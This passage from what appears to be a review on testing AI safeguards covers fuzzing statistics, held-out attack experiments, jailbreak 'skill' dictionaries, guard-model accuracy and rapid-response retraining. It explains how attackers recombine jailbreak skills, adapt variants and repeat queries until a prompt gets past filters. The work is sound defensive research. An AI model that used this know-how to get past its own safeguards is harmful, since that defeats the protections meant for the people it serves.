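Defenders have had more success by making certain attacks impossible. Many zero-days exploit mistakes in how a program handles memory. In the older languages C and C++, a program can write data past the end of the space reserved for it, or keep using space it has already given up. An attacker can use either mistake to take control of the device. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent these mistakes, either by rejecting the faulty code before the program runs or by stopping the program when the mistake occurs.

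Google now writes much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages. It left most of the old code alone because memory flaws are concentrated in new or recently changed code. According to Google, memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, and fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The company estimated that Android's Rust code had about 1,000 times fewer such flaws per line than its C and C++ code.

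This protection works without a list of attacks because the language rules out a whole class of mistakes. The programmer doesn't need to know which one an attacker would have found, or how. Like the guarantees described in the previous section, it covers only a defined set. Memory-safety flaws accounted for roughly 35% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025. Most of the others involved different problems, such as a device that accepts commands hidden in ordinary input or fails to check who is logging in, and no choice of programming language would have removed all of these.

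Attackers also shift to the weaknesses that defenses leave open. Ablon reported that defenses introduced around 2007 changed the kind of memory flaw that exploit writers used. In 2025, Charrier and colleagues examined attacks that broke out of the sandbox, the sealed area in which a browser runs code from websites. The attacks all went through the operating system or the hardware underneath, rather than through a general weakness in the sandbox itself. This is still progress for defenders, because some of these attacks work only on particular devices.

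Charrier and colleagues describe one remaining class, design flaws, that is especially relevant to AI. In a design flaw, the software does exactly what its makers intended, but what they intended was unsafe. Such flaws are harder to detect because nothing malfunctions. Misuse in an unlisted category is similarly hard to detect because the model is giving competent help, as its developer trained it to do.

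For AI systems, the nearest equivalent to a memory-safe language is probably withholding a capability, as in the earlier example of an agent barred from transferring money. Knowledge is much harder to withhold, because the biology that could help someone grow a pathogen overlaps with the biology a medical researcher needs.

### Limits of the comparison

AI companies that run a model on their own servers have some advantages over software makers. They can change the model for every user at once, whereas software fixes can be slow to reach users. When Beer wrote in November 2022, the maker of a graphics chip had already fixed several flaws, but the fixes had not reached affected phones, including Google's own. AI companies can also keep records of every request, while Bilge and Dumitras had to rely on customers who agreed to share theirs. After discovering a jailbreak, a company could search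 its logs for earlier uses and measure how long the attack had gone unnoticed. Companies don't have these advantages with models that people can download and run themselves.

The attackers differ too. Governments and companies that sell spyware were behind many of the 2025 zero-days that Google could attribute, and they have the money and skill to develop an attack and the patience to keep it secret. The novices in Anthropic's threat model are more like the criminals in Bilge and Dumitras's data who started attacking after a flaw was disclosed, and they may have to wait for someone else to publish a jailbreak. The time a flaw stays secret may also be changing, now that AI systems can find flaws that people overlooked for years. RAND's figures on rediscovery come from a time when people did most of the searching.

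The most important difference is in how flaws are repaired. A software flaw is usually in a particular piece of code. An engineer can find it, change it, rerun the attack and read the surrounding code for other routes to the same mistake, so Stone can reasonably ask for patches that are correct and comprehensive. A language model has no faulty line to correct because its behavior comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together. More training against one jailbreak may leave a similar one working or make the model refuse harmless requests. Developers can often block a known jailbreak quickly by updating a classifier outside the model, but the weakness in the model remains. Software companies can sometimes establish that they have closed every route to a flaw, but AI developers usually have to infer this from the attacks their testers have tried.

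## Automated testing: what fuzzing finds and how to estimate what it misses

Software testers also have to judge a program by the tests they ran, and they have developed ways to estimate what those tests missed. Most of this work concerns fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Fuzzing often finds flaws that nobody had described in advance, so it is a natural model for testing AI safeguards against unforeseen attacks. But the estimates apply only to inputs like the ones tested, and attackers can choose different ones.

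### How fuzzing works

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, traced fuzzing to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a telephone line. Noise on the line added stray characters to the commands, which crashed basic programs. The researchers wrote a program called fuzz that produced random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard programs on several versions of the Unix operating system. Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung, depending on the version. One flaw came from the same programming practice as a security hole that the Internet worm, an early self-spreading program, had exploited. In 1995, Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the tests in *Fuzz Revisited* and found that the systems had noticeably improved but still failed at significant rates.

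Random characters seldom get far into a program that requires a valid image, because the program rejects them immediately. Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL and LibFuzzer get further by tracking which parts of the program each input reaches. The fuzzer starts with a few sample files, picks one, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. If the changed file makes the program take a branch that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection for further changes. Over millions of rounds, the files reach deeper parts of the program, even though the fuzzer has no description of the image format.

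Google has used such tools on open-source software since December 2016, in a service called OSS-Fuzz. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reported that five months after launch, the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities, in 47 projects. By May 2025, it had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page.

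### What would count as a crash

A fuzzer doesn't need a description of the flaw because a crash is a bad sign in almost any program. Testers also add tools called sanitizers, which catch errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. AddressSanitizer, for example, reports when a program uses memory it shouldn't, even if the program would have kept running.

Fuzzing works less well for flaws that don't disrupt the program. An attacker exploiting Log4Shell could make software fetch and run hostile code without crashing it. Somebody had to recognise that kind of behaviour as a failure before a fuzzer could be set up to look for it. Google announced improvements to help OSS-Fuzz catch Log4Shell in December 2021, the month the flaw became public.

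Most AI misuse doesn't cause a crash or other visible failure. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen finishes its answer normally, so testers need another sign that something has gone wrong. They usually use a judge, a second model that scores answers for harmful content. A tester with such a judge can discover new attack techniques but probably not new categories of misuse, and the same is true of a red team working from a fixed set of harmful requests.

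The judge also makes mistakes, and when real failures are rare, its false alarms can outnumber them, as they do with anomaly detectors. A crash detector for memory errors almost entirely avoids this problem.

AI agents may offer the closest counterpart to a crash, because their actions leave traces that an ordinary program can check. A tester could plant a fake password and count any attempt to use it as a failure, without knowing why the agent did it. That would help detect theft from the system the agent works on, but not the false clinic bookings imagined earlier, where the closest counterpart to a crash would be a complaint from the clinic after the harm had begun.

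### Estimating what the tests missed

While breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate the probability of something that has never happened (*When To Stop Fuzzing*, in The Fuzzing Book). Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many species they have yet to find. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species and each test as a caught animal.

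Let *n* be the number of tests and *f*₁ the number of failure types that appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next test reveals a new type ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

If 10,000 tests show 5 failure types exactly once each, the chance that the next test will reveal a new type is about 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. Each of those five failures came from a test whose failure type appeared in none of the other 9,999, so the next test should produce a new type about as often. Failure types that appeared more than once don't affect the estimate.

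The estimate can be wrong, and the proven limit on its error is loose. A result by McAllester and Ortiz, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates, guarantees with 95% confidence that the error is at most

1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *n*).

For 10,000 tests, the guaranteed limit on the error is about 5.1 percentage points, a hundred times the estimate. Shrinking that limit to the size of the estimate would take roughly 100 million tests. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the limit has to hold for every possible mix of failures, but a tester who needs a guarantee cannot count on that.

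When the tests show no failures, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. Testers can instead use the rule of three, which says that after *n* independent tests with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If each test fails with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the bound. With no failures in 3,000 tests, the bound is about 0.1%, or up to 1,000 failures in a million similar attempts. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

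Independence is easy to lose in tests of AI safeguards. If a developer makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 known jailbreaks, and versions of the same jailbreak tend to succeed or fail together, the developer has closer to 30 independent tests. The bound is then about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Böhme found a way to estimate the remaining risk of flaws even when a fuzzer has caused no crashes. The fuzzer still keeps reaching new branches or paths through the code, and the chance that the next input does anything new, harmless or not, is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new flaw. Böhme ran AFL on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates became more accurate as testing continued.

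Later work corrected two problems with this estimate. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) pointed out that coverage-guided fuzzers learn from earlier inputs, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during testing, whereas the original estimate assumes it stays fixed. The estimate can also be far too high, because a single run may reach hundreds of new branches at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run takes a rarely used route and raises the number of branches seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives a "probability" of more than ten. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such branch, which gives 3 in 100. On eight real programs, this cut the estimate's typical error to a fifth. The older estimate errs on the safe side,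 but a tester relying on it to decide when to stop would waste about seven times as much time.

Language models have no obvious equivalent of a new branch. They perform largely the same calculations for every prompt, so a tester cannot tell from the code whether a prompt has triggered a new kind of behavior. Someone has to decide which answers or failures count as different types, and the estimate depends on that decision. Testing a situation once also shows little about how reliably a system handles it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore adapts Good-Turing to estimate the share of a system's use that will involve situations its developer has seen fewer than a set number of times.

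### Why each new flaw costs more

Running a fuzzer on more machines finds the same flaws much sooner but adds few new ones. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and calculated what larger numbers of machines would have achieved. They calculated that 512 machines could find in under a minute the flaws that took one machine nearly six hours. But each additional flaw found within a fixed time might require twice as many machines as the last.

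The reason is that fuzzers find the easy flaws first. If flaw *i* has probability *pᵢ* of appearing on any one input, the expected number of flaws found after *n* random inputs is the sum of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*n* over all the flaws. If a program has four flaws, which appear on one input in a thousand, one in ten thousand, one in a hundred thousand and one in a million, the fuzzer needs about a thousand inputs to find the first and about ten times as many for each successive flaw. The probabilities of real flaws are less evenly spaced, but Böhme and Falk saw the same general pattern in their data.

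A defender who fuzzes its software heavily before an attacker does can gain an advantage. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new, then uses 2.5 million machines and finds five critical flaws. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month. An AI developer that ran an enormous number of automated attacks and fixed every failure could gain a similar lead, but only over attackers who generate their prompts in much the same way.

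### Attackers choose different inputs

All these estimates assume that future inputs resemble the test inputs, though they can tolerate a limited difference. If an attacker were at most ten times as likely as the tester to send any given input, the attacker's success rate would be at most ten times the tester's failure rate, and a bound of 0.1% would become 1%. But a deliberate attacker who finds the one prompt in a million that works can send it every time. The success rate σ in Amer and colleagues' formula would then be close to 1, even though the tester had correctly measured a failure rate of one in a million.

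Böhme limited the estimates to flaws within the fuzzer's own search space. In 2026, AI systems provided a good test of how many flaws lie outside it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview model the source code of widely used programs and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to check them.

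One of the programs was FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. OSS-Fuzz had already found 17 vulnerabilities in it by May 2017, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz such software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg that had been exploitable for 16 years. According to Anthropic, the flaw was in a line of code that automated testing tools had already run, so a tester who measured progress by lines covered would have counted that line as tested. The flaw appears only when a video frame has a structure very different from any in ordinary video. Random changes to ordinary files would almost never produce such a frame, but someone who understood the code could build one deliberately.

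That flaw was not especially dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was more serious because it let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The rising costs that Böhme and Falk describe apply to repeated use of one method, and a new method can make discovery cheap again, at least for a while.

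Carlini and colleagues' comparison between models shows how badly an estimate can fail when the tester changes. They ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into software from OSS-Fuzz and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached level three once and never higher. If the entry points are treated as independent tests, the rule of three would put the chance of a level-five result, complete control of the program, below about 0.04%. Mythos Preview achieved it on ten targets, or about 0.14%, more than three times the bound. The calculation was sound for Opus 4.6 but did not apply to a more capable model testing the same software.

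Even trillions of inputs can't expose a flaw in code they never reach, and some old flaws survived for this simple reason. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes a low-severity flaw that had been in the encryption library OpenSSL for 25 years. It surfaced when the project repaired a broken harness, the code that connects a fuzzer to the program under test. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a safeguard in a set-up that differs from the released product.

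### How many of the new findings are real

Anthropic's totals are much larger than these few examples, but less certain. Its Project Glasswing gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws before others found them. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in May, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were both real and high or critical in severity.

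Outsiders were more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. About five months after the project began, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared the claims with Anthropic's public ledger. The total had risen to 26,153 findings, but the ledger listed only 2,736. It showed 202 of these as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Of five findings reported in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, one was confirmed as a vulnerability.

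The withdrawals are weaker evidence against the findings than they seem, since withdrawing a mistaken report is probably quicker than repairing a real flaw. But until maintainers have dealt with more of the findings, nobody outside Anthropic can say how many of the 26,153 are real or serious. Whatever the total, maintainers have confirmed and fixed several flaws in heavily fuzzed software, which is enough to argue against relying on earlier tests.

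Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because AddressSanitizer could confirm them. They sent Firefox's developers 112 such bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all proved real. AI can therefore greatly improve the search for failures, but the search still depends on a reliable sign of failure, which tests for misuse usually lack.

### Forecasting rare failures in language models

A language model can refuse a request once and answer the same request later, because its answers are partly random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without jailbreaks. When they took only the most likely answer to each question, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. When they drew 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. The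 figure for Olmo 3 7B, the most cautious of the five, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These models are much weaker than the leading systems and had no outer classifiers, but the result shows that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, a standard way to study rare events. They altered the model's activations to make a version that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that version, and corrected for the change. If *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *x*, *q*(*x*) is the altered model's, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the average of

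*h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*).

An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give as the original therefore counts for only a thousandth as much. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Rewording a question could change that probability by several orders of magnitude, even when the new wording wasn't meant as an attack, so a good estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

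Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures among many more questions than they had tested. They measured *p*, the probability that a question produces the unwanted behaviour, and converted it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), that rises with *p*. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern:

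log(share of questions scoring above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

The researchers fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended the line. The worst of *n* questions in deployment should score near the level that only 1 in *n* questions exceeds. A developer can therefore forecast a failure before seeing one, by measuring how close the worst test questions came to causing it.

To check this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples to predict the worst result in larger ones. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, their forecasts for the worst single question underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasts this accurate are useful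 for deciding whether a rare failure deserves attention, although a tenfold error is large when the harm is severe. The main tests used Claude models from 2024 and measured the probability of specific harmful text, so they did not show how well the method works on current systems with several safeguards.

They also found that the combined risk could be high even when each question was unlikely to succeed. If question *i* has probability *pᵢ* of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 minus the product of the terms (1 − *pᵢ*). A thousand questions that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance give about a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. An attacker who can keep asking doesn't need a reliable jailbreak, which is one reason to limit or suspend accounts that keep triggering refusals.

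Deciding when to stop testing raises another difficulty. A developer who checks the bound after every test and stops as soon as it looks good may be stopping on a lucky streak, so the 95% confidence no longer holds. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, deal with this by means of an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some value *u*. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by

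1 + λ(*u* − *x*),

where *x* is 1 if the test reveals a new type and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the true chance stays at *u* or above, the gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below *u*, and the developer can check after every test. With λ = 1 and *u* = 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 tests without a new failure, which is the rule of three again. The full method combines many bet sizes and starting points, since real testing turns up new failures along the way.

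On records of real coding agents, this method gave tighter bounds than a Good-Turing estimate adjusted for repeated checking. It also lets the developer count a failure as new only if existing fixes would not have stopped it. Li and colleagues' method can also correct for a difference between the test tasks and real use if the developer knows what the difference is.

Developers usually don't know how attackers will use a model. Li and colleagues prove that the chance of a new failure never rises as testing continues, but the proof assumes a fixed pattern of use. If someone published a universal jailbreak, that chance could rise overnight. Jones and colleagues likewise studied only attackers who do not adapt. They suggest continuing the forecasts after release, using the questions people send. This could give early warning of an attacker who tries many prompts and gradually gets closer to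 one that works, but not of an attacker who starts with a prompt that already works.

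## Controlled experiments: defenses tested on attacks left out of training

Researchers can simulate an unforeseen attack on a small scale by training a defense on some known attacks, testing it on others, and comparing the results.

The comparison needs several baselines. If a defense stops 60% of held-out attacks, that is a good result when an undefended model stops 10% of them, but it shows no benefit when the undefended model also stops 60%. It also helps to know how many of those attacks the defense would stop if it had been trained on them. If the answer is only 65%, then 60% is close to the best result possible. Finally, researchers have to check how often the defense blocks harmless inputs, because a defense that blocks everything would stop every held-out attack.

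### Image classifiers

Most early experiments used image classifiers, since changes to a picture are easy to define and measure. The usual defense was adversarial training, in which developers alter pictures to fool the model and then train it to label the altered pictures correctly. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) asked how far this protects against other kinds of alteration. They took models trained on the two most common attacks, which limit either the change to each pixel or the total change to the picture, and tested them on six other attacks, including four they invented, such as artificial fog and snow.

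For each held-out attack, they calculated

score = 100 × (accuracy of the defense) / (accuracy of a model trained on that attack),

using totals over six strengths of the attack. A score of 100 means that the defense did as well as one that knew what was coming. An undefended model averaged 14.0 across the six attacks, and the best model trained on a single common attack averaged 50.7. Models trained on the attack they faced scored above 80 and often above 90. Kang and colleagues concluded that existing defenses gave "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". That seems a little harsh on the best model, which got about halfway from no defense to advance notice.

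Their more worrying result was that extra training could weaken a model against attacks left out of training. Training on stronger versions of the per-pixel attack raised the score against that attack from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average against the held-out attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. A developer who tested only on the training attack would have missed the decline. Training on both common attacks together took twice as much computation and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9. A later version of the work, *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, is more encouraging. It introduces eighteen new attacks and describes "a rich space of techniques" that help against unforeseen ones.

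*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ran a larger comparison of 16 defenses against 180 attacks, with nine types at 20 strengths each. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) later summarised the result as a robustness of 3.30% for the best defense on its worst attack. The number is correct but, like Kang and colleagues' score, it compares the defense with a model trained on that attack, rather than giving the share of pictures the defense labelled correctly. If the specially trained model labelled half the pictures correctly, a score of 3.30 would mean that the defense labelled 1.65% correctly. The defense's true accuracy can't be higher than 3.30%, so the summary, if anything, makes the defense sound better than it was.

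Judging a defense by the worst of 180 attacks is a severe test, and the best average score in the same benchmark was 67.76. But the three defenses that did best on their worst attack ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average score. In a separate experiment, extra training data raised the average score but made little difference to the worst one. A developer who picks a defense by its average score could therefore end up with one that is weaker against an attacker who can choose which attack to use.

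Newer methods do much better against some individual held-out attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a model on one common attack. Its accuracy was 69.7% against that attack but 2.08% against a held-out attack that slightly moves pixels. They then added a penalty for letting an attack shift the model's label scores, an idea closely related to the training for steady features discussed under proofs. Accuracy against the held-out attack rose to 48.23%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than two percentage points. In a wider test, however, none of their models labelled more than 8.36% of pictures correctly when the attacker could use whichever of twelve attacks worked best on each picture.

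### Jailbreaks as combinations of old skills

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that new jailbreaks are mostly new combinations of "adversarial skills" used in earlier attacks. This is a testable form of the expectation that new attacks will resemble old ones.

They began with 32 papers on attacks, published over two years. An automated process extracted the skills from each attack and compressed them into a smaller "dictionary" of basic ones, and language models wrote a readable description of each. The dictionary is sparse, which means that a few entries should be enough to describe any one attack. In the standard form of this method, each skill is a list of numbers, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and an attack *x* is approximately a weighted sum of them:

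*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*d*ₖ,

where most of the weights *a* are zero. An attack that combined three known skills would have three weights above zero. Anything left over that no small combination can reproduce is new.

Dabas and colleagues found that small combinations of earlier skills explained unseen attacks well, and that the explanations kept improving as the dictionary covered more skills. The improvement is less informative than it sounds, because a larger dictionary can always describe an attack at least as well as a smaller one by giving the extra entries a weight of zero. The breadth of the skills also matters, since a skill as broad as "give a false reason for asking" would fit a great many jailbreaks without helping a classifier recognise any of them.

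Training provides a better test of whether the skills are useful. Dabas and colleagues trained models on many different combinations of basic skills instead of on a collection of complete attacks. The models became substantially more resistant to unseen attacks, including ones that unfold over several messages, and still refused few harmless requests. Covering more skills was key, and adding more data was not enough by itself. A thousand rewordings of one jailbreak may therefore help a developer less than a few examples of a skill the training data lacked. Project Zero drew much the same lesson from incomplete software patches.

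The hypothesis is based on published attacks, which may be more repetitive than the ones defenders will face. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, that most attacks still depend on strategies designed by people, which often reuse fixed patterns. Researchers read each other's papers and can publish a variation on an old attack if it works. As with zero-days, attackers may also turn to more original methods once developers have blocked the old combinations, so recombined attacks could make up a smaller share in the future than they have in the past.

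### Guard models on new prompts

Other experiments test defenses that developers can already download. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, examined ten guard models, publicly available classifiers that screen prompts for a chatbot. The test had 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that Young's study had written itself. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as ordinary business or research. Accuracy fell on the new prompts for all nine models in the published comparison, by between 6.5 and 57.2 percentage points. Five of them show how differently the models behaved:

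| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Harmful prompts blocked, both sets | Harmless prompts allowed, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 97.3% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49.9% | 65.7% |

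The drops in accuracy don't all show that a defense does worse on new attacks, because the two sets have different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. The public set includes hundreds of harmless prompts, whereas 135 of the 145 new ones are harmful. LlamaGuard-3-8B allows nearly everything, so it does well on harmless prompts and badly on harmful ones in either set. Its drop from 51.1% to 24.8% is about what the change in proportions alone would produce. Qwen3Guard, however, was worse at blocking the new harmful prompts. It was right on about 91% of public prompts overall and about 91% of harmless ones, so it must have blocked roughly 91% of the harmful public prompts too. On the new set, it was right about a third of the time.

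Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B ranked first on that measure. But it blocked only about half of all harmful prompts and wrongly blocked about a third of harmless ones. A small drop in accuracy means little when accuracy was low to begin with, so accuracy on new prompts and the false alarm rate are probably better guides than the size of the drop.

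There are other reasons to treat the 33.8% cautiously. The new set is small, with a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points, and the people who wrote it may have favoured prompts they expected to succeed. One published example is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which a sensible classifier might well allow. The models may also have scored highly on public prompts because those prompts were in their training data, although Young could not establish this. All ten models were small, with at most nine billion parameters, and the study left out commercial systems because their terms of service restrict such tests.

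Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran ten published jailbreak methods against seven language models and checked the prompts and answers with six filters. At least one filter could detect nearly every method. Many of the methods were known to succeed over 90% of the time against models with no filter, so earlier studies probably exaggerated the danger to systems that use filters.

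However, "at least one filter" is a low bar. One of the six, PromptGuard, caught almost everything, but it also flagged every harmless prompt the researchers tried on similar subjects. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model, did better. It usually let through less than 5% of the jailbreaks and flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. Those prompts were deliberately difficult, such as a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved, so o3 would probably flag far less of ordinary traffic. Still, a developer has to choose filters before knowing which attack is coming. Running all six and blocking whatever any of them flagged would have blocked every harmless prompt in the test, because PromptGuard flagged them all.

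These results are compatible with Young's. The ten methods were already public, and some were about two years old. Most were designed to fool the language model, not a separate filter. Xin and colleagues therefore showed that filters can stop many well-known attacks, which is useful because most misuse probably relies on such attacks. They did not test a filter on attacks that were new to its makers.

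### Retraining from a few examples

If some new attacks will always get through, a developer can try to make each one work only briefly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defense could learn from a few successful examples of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at a range of harmful requests, and the researchers used these to retrain a classifier that screened prompts. They adjusted the classifier's threshold so that it would not simply refuse more prompts of every kind.

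After the defense had seen one example of each strategy, the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6% on average. Peng and colleagues also tested a modified version of each strategy that the defense had not seen, to simulate an attacker who adjusts a jailbreak after it stops working, and the success rate of these variants fell by 93.6%. Much of the benefit came from the imitations. Across both tests, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the classifier had no imitations, compared with 1.3% when it had the full set.

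The kind of defense mattered too. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to match the jailbreaks, like the signatures in an intrusion detector. The patterns worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of their effect on the variants than the retrained classifier did. Snort's fixed rules had a similar weakness.

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 100 times a day and the developer takes ten days to notice it and retrain the classifier, by which time attackers have succeeded 1,000 times. If they keep trying the same jailbreak at the same rate and the retrained classifier cuts successes by 99.6%, they will succeed about 142 more times in the remaining 355 days of the year. Noticing the attack two days earlier would prevent 200 successes, while making the retrained classifier perfect would prevent only those 142. But if the attackers all switch to an equally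 effective variant and the classifier cuts its successes by 93.6%, they will succeed about 2,270 more times unless the developer responds again. The developer therefore has to keep watching for new variants after retraining.

Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer would notice a harmful answer, which a second system could identify after the user had received it. They warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can cause great harm, and that it works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers. This supports using rapid response against the novices in Anthropic's threat model, but it offers much less protection against someone who needs one missing detail. The researchers also point out that attackers who know how the retraining works might design attacks to evade it.

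Anthropic has since described a similar procedure for its own classifiers, but repeated retraining can also weaken older protections. In 2025, Dai and colleagues retrained an image model on each new attack in turn. When they retrained it on only the second attack, accuracy against the first fell from 69.7% to 45.45%. After retraining on a third, accuracy against the second fell from 54.5% to 11.17%. The penalty for shifting scores cut these drops to about 8 and 14 percentage points. Mixing old attacks into the retraining also helped. Chatbot classifiers may lose less of their earlier protection than these small image models did, but a developer who retrains often should rerun every old attack each time.

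### What a held-out attack can stand for

In most of these experiments, the researchers already had working code for the held-out attack and chose to leave it out of training. A defense will look good if the held-out attack is closely related to one in the training set, and bad if it is very different. Splitting the attacks by date, as Holm did, removes some of this choice. Explaining later jailbreaks in terms of skills seen in earlier ones, as Dabas and colleagues did, is closer to a split by date than a random split is.

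Keeping an attack out of training is also harder with language models. Developers usually build a classifier on top of a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, which may include the papers that describe the attack. Researchers can leave the attack out of the final stage of training without knowing whether the earlier text described it, which would be impossible for an attack that nobody had invented yet.

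The number of attack strategies limits the conclusions more than the number of prompts does. Peng and colleagues tested hundreds of prompts but only six strategies. If a defense blocked all six unseen strategies, and these were a random sample of everything attackers might invent, up to 39% of new strategies could still work, according to the exact calculation behind the rule of three. With 32 strategies, the figure would be about 9%. Real samples are not random, so the true uncertainty is larger.

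Averages can also hide the one attack that a deliberate attacker would choose. The image experiments expose such weaknesses because they report the worst case and because the attacker adjusts each picture to fool the model being tested. Many jailbreak experiments report averages over prompts that nobody has adjusted to beat the defense. This may partly explain why results look so much better for text than for images. But not all text results are good. *Steering Beyond the Support* reports that defenses which adjust a model's activations also fail on unseen attacks when they depend on a fixed training set.

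All of these experiments mainly test attack techniques. None sets out to train a defense on some misuse categories and test it on others, so they provide almost no evidence about harms that nobody listed. Young's experiment may come closest, though by accident. The ten guard models it tested together made the wrong decision on 96.8% of the prompts that presented corporate espionage as normal business. The disguise may have caused these errors, or some of the models' developers may never have listed corporate espionage as a harm. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

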